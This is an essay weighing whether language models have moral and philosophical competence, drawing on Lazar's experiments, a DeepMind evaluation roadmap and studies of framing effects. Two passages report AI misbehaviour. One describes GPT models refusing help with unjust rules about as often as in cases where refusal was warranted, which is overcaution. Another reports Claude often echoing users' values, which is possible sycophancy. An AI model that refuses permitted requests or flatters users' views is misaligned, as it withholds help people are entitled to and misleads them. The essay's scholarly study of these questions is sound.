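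Professional advisers have the same difficulty. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethicists can be real experts, but that a central obstacle is finding feedback on how good they are. Language models get far more feedback than any hospital ethicist, but when people rank a model's answers, the rankings mostly show which answers they liked. Using another model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework.

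### The case for crediting models with an ability

The best argument for the favourable reading starts from how people judge each other. A philosophy examiner can't inspect a student's understanding directly, so she reads the student's essays, asks some questions, and gives credit for apt answers that the student can't have memorised. If a model keeps giving apt answers to new questions, it seems to deserve the same credit by the same standard. That the model is a program that predicts text isn't enough reason to withhold the credit, unless there is some reason to think that such a program would fail where the student would succeed.

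The favourable reading also explains well why a model can give relevant replies to letters written after its training. The model must at least be able to combine what it has learned in ways that fit the case, and that is much of what people call moral reasoning.

Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and philosophy at Imperial College London, calls language models "compelling conversationalists" in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). He says that earlier faults, such as patchy reasoning, are becoming less pronounced, and he includes some of the models' writing in an appendix. His subject is consciousness, which he approaches in the manner of Wittgenstein, by asking how people use the word with one another instead of looking for something hidden behind the behaviour. A similar approach to competence would favour the models, because the main evidence would be long experience of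 talking with them.

This support is limited, though. Models impress Shanahan partly because they can adopt an endless variety of personas, and someone who can argue as anybody is a good conversation partner but not necessarily a good judge of arguments. He also wants any eventual consensus about such systems to take account of how they work inside. He co-wrote the Haas paper, so he evidently sees no conflict between enjoying conversations with models and wanting better tests of their moral competence.

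In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He calls the ability to reason well about a single case "local" competence, and thinks that for cases described in text it is "either solved or solvable".

His evidence includes experiments as well as impressions. For *Discerning What Matters*, he and his colleagues had people and models analyse twelve cases. Judges who didn't know the source of each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models tended to do worse relative to the humans. A later project, evidently the one in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used 1,000 generated cases and no human raters. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, and gave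 largely the same list when the researchers surrounded the case with irrelevant details, an unrelated chat or distracting remarks.

The test measures only whether a model's lists are stable, not whether they are right, so a model could pass by missing the same feature both times. Lazar allows that the test may be too easy for good models, although a very small one had trouble with it. He also says that whoever condenses a real situation to a page has already noticed most of what matters. For example, the woman who writes to an advice column about her aunt's diaries has already realised that her promise is a moral problem.

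Naming the same features doesn't guarantee the same judgment either. Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two findings are compatible if such context affects how models weigh considerations more than whether they notice them. If so, Lazar's test covers the part of moral reasoning that models do best.

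### The case for doubt

The comparison with a student assumes that good essays on new questions seldom come from someone who doesn't understand them. But developers train models on an enormous amount of human argument and then reward the answers that people rate highly, which favors text that sounds right. This may also produce good reasoning, since good reasoning often sounds right, but a model could earn high ratings without it.

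Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a student who understands a problem writes a convincing answer 95% of the time, and one who doesn't understand it manages this 10% of the time. If an examiner starts out thinking that understanding and its absence are equally likely, a convincing answer should raise her confidence in the student to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that a model without understanding, but with the right training, writes a convincing answer 80% of the time. Then the same convincing answer raises her confidence only to

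0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The answer is just as good, but she has learned almost nothing. Reading twenty more answers will help less than one might expect, because the training that made the first one sound right could do the same for the others.

This argument is better than the more common one that models can't reason because they only predict words. Predicting words well may require reasoning. To predict the last line of an unfamiliar proof, for example, a model may have to do some of the mathematics. In IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning", since models generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That describes the task, but doesn't settle what a model has to do internally to perform it well.

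IBM Think also reports that Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations and found that Claude often echoed the user's values and strongly resisted requests in only about 3% of cases. This fits the idea that models take their cues from the conversation. But most people who ask for help with personal growth don't need resistance, and a tactful human adviser would often echo their values too. Distinguishing tact from imitation would require conversations in which a good adviser should disagree.

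The skeptical reading therefore shows only that convincing answers are poor evidence of philosophical competence, which models may still have. Better evidence would come from questions to which the most plausible-sounding answer is wrong.

### The tests that Google DeepMind's researchers propose

Much of the Haas paper is about how to write such questions. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, says that most existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments, which doesn't rule out imitation.

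According to UAB, the researchers first propose testing models on new, deliberately awkward cases, because models have already been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance might react to this as it would to incest, while one that followed the reasons would check whether the people involved had done any of the things that make incest wrong.

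The researchers also want to vary the details of each case, both those that matter morally and those that don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added but not when the day changes. Both tests are needed because a model that condemned every lie would pass the tests that changed only the day, and one that answered erratically would often change its answer when it should.

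Finally, they want to ask the same question in different formats. They cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' responses, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold. That conclusion may be too sweeping for long written advice, which doesn't depend on option labels, but the effect of labels is a serious problem for studies that infer a model's moral views from multiple-choice answers.

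A further difficulty is what the researchers call pluralism, which UAB explains as the variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life. UAB says they would like a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* emphasises that a single model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 dilemmas, provides some evidence of this. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ethical approach more than the other models did when its instructions favoured either duties or outcomes. Such flexibility is useful for teaching philosophy, which requires arguing from different perspectives, but it is a fault when a user asks what to do and the answer depends on instructions the user can't see.

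Passing these tests would be good evidence of an ability that carries over to new questions, because a model can't easily get the whole pattern of changes right just by sounding wise. Judging by UAB's account, the paper proposes the tests but doesn't report results from them. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

Lazar reports mixed results from similar tests. In one, his team wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, each version having more of whatever made the statement worth choosing. A series might, for example, involve saving one life, then two, and so on. When asked directly, models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The team then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one. The best models scored between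 70% and 80%, where a higher score evidently means fewer violations of this rule, and a base model (one without the later training that makes it an assistant) scored 10%.

So the models could say which version was better but didn't always choose accordingly. They were more coherent on subjects their developers had probably trained them on. Lazar suspects that their good judgment may not extend much beyond that training, though he hasn't yet tested this. If he is right, good answers on familiar subjects don't show that a model would judge well on unfamiliar ones, where a general ability would matter most.

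In another test, users asked for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and the researchers added some cases in which a refusal would be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified, while Claude and Gemini did better at telling the cases apart. Lazar attributes the GPT models' poor result to their training, not a lack of ability. A prompt that doesn't ask for help might show whether they can recognise a bad rule.

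### Advising well and doing moral philosophy

A model might pass all these tests and still be good only at applying moral considerations that most people already accept. This is a real skill, and advice columns call for it. *Position* argues that researchers have focused much more on whether models share human values than on whether they can work out what those values require in practice. Moral philosophers also question the considerations themselves. Returning to the example of the aunt's diaries shows how different that is.

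Suppose again that a woman promised her dying aunt that nobody would read the diaries. This time her cousin wants them because a doctor suspects an inherited heart condition, and the diaries may record how their grandmother died. A good adviser would say that the promise still matters but that a serious risk to health can outweigh it, and that the woman should break it as little as possible. She could look for the passage about their grandmother's death herself, tell her cousin what it says, and put the diaries away. The adviser might also ask whether the doctor can test the cousin directly, which might make the diaries unnecessary. *Discerning What Matters* counts recognising missing information as one of five parts of moral competence.

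This advice takes good judgment but doesn't require a new idea about promises. A philosopher might ask why the promise binds the woman at all. On one common view, a promise gives its recipient a right, which they can waive. The aunt can no longer waive anything, and she will never find out if her niece breaks the promise, so it isn't clear whom the niece would wrong by breaking it.

The philosopher could answer that people have a stake in what happens to the things they care about, even after they die, so the niece would wrong the woman her aunt once was. But this seems too strong, because it would let a dying shopkeeper bind his son for life by making him promise to run the shop forever. The philosopher might therefore revise the principle so that a promise to someone who has died keeps its full force only over matters that were that person's to control. That would include the aunt's private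 thoughts but not the son's career. The revised principle also helps explain the advice about the diaries, since the cause of the grandmother's death affects her relatives' health and so wasn't the aunt's secret alone.

The principle may still be wrong. If a dying mother makes her daughter promise to finish a degree, many people would think the promise carries considerable weight, even though the daughter's education is her own affair. The philosopher then has to revise the principle again or argue that those people are mistaken. The adviser can help the woman without settling any of this, and a philosopher who settled it might still write her a tactless, useless letter.

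Cholbi would object to separating the two so sharply, since he thinks expert advice has to rest on the correct theory. But people with quite different theories could accept the same answer to the woman's problem, and many ordinary dilemmas are like this. Galatolo and colleagues add that the validity of the reasoning behind a piece of advice doesn't depend on who or what produced it. A model could therefore give the woman sound advice without being a moral agent or a philosopher.

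Examiners could test whether a model can do the philosopher's part by giving it the principle about people's stake in what happens after they die and asking for the best objection. They would then ask the model to revise the principle, and they would check the revision against cases they had written beforehand, such as the mother and the degree. They should also note whether the model ever defends the principle against a bad objection, because a model that always concedes isn't revising its views for good reasons. In the Counterexample Game, which came close to such a test, repeated revision didn't make definitions more accurate.

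Originality would be harder to check. Philosophers have written a great deal about promises to the dead and whether the dead can be harmed, so a model might produce the shopkeeper objection by rewording an old argument. That would be fine for an adviser, since the woman wants help and doesn't care whether it is original. But a contribution to moral theory has to add something new, and only a specialist who knows the literature could tell whether it did.

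### Would human ethicists pass?

Defenders of the models can reply that human ethicists would fail some of these tests too, and there is evidence for this. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers, including specialists in ethics, read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. When Zhu and Lazar used two models to check philosophers' criteria for MoReBench, the models often marked them as breaking the benchmark's own rules.

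The reply is a good objection to some uses of the tests. If philosophers also change their verdicts when the order of the cases changes, the same behavior in a model isn't evidence that it lacks anything philosophers have. Showing that models fall short of human experts requires results from experts tested under the same conditions, which many studies don't provide.

But the reply doesn't show that we can infer competence from good answers. If philosophers and models both fail a test, the test may be too demanding, or philosophers may be less competent than they think. Neither possibility is evidence that the models are competent. A professor whose judgments depend on the order of the cases may also have spent twenty years defending a theory against critics and revising it when their objections succeeded, which is other evidence of competence. Models don't yet have a comparable record, and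 answers to separate questions can't provide one.

Lazar considers the objection that demanding coherence holds AI to a higher standard than people. He answers that people's lapses do less damage because people are restrained in other ways, such as by institutions that hold them to account and neighbours who object. He adds that human limits shouldn't determine what we aim for in machines. This second point is about how good models should be, not whether they are competent now. A hospital choosing a system to help allocate organs could reasonably demand more consistency than it gets from its doctors, since the same flaw would recur in every case the system handled. But for judging philosophical competence, matching good philosophers seems the fairer standard.

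That standard may be harder to meet than the defenders expect, because models and philosophers may fail in different ways. The order of the cases affects the judgments of both, but it would be surprising if ethicists changed their judgments because a case was labelled "(A)" instead of "Case 1". Giving a group of ethicists the same reordered and relabelled cases would show which failures only models have.
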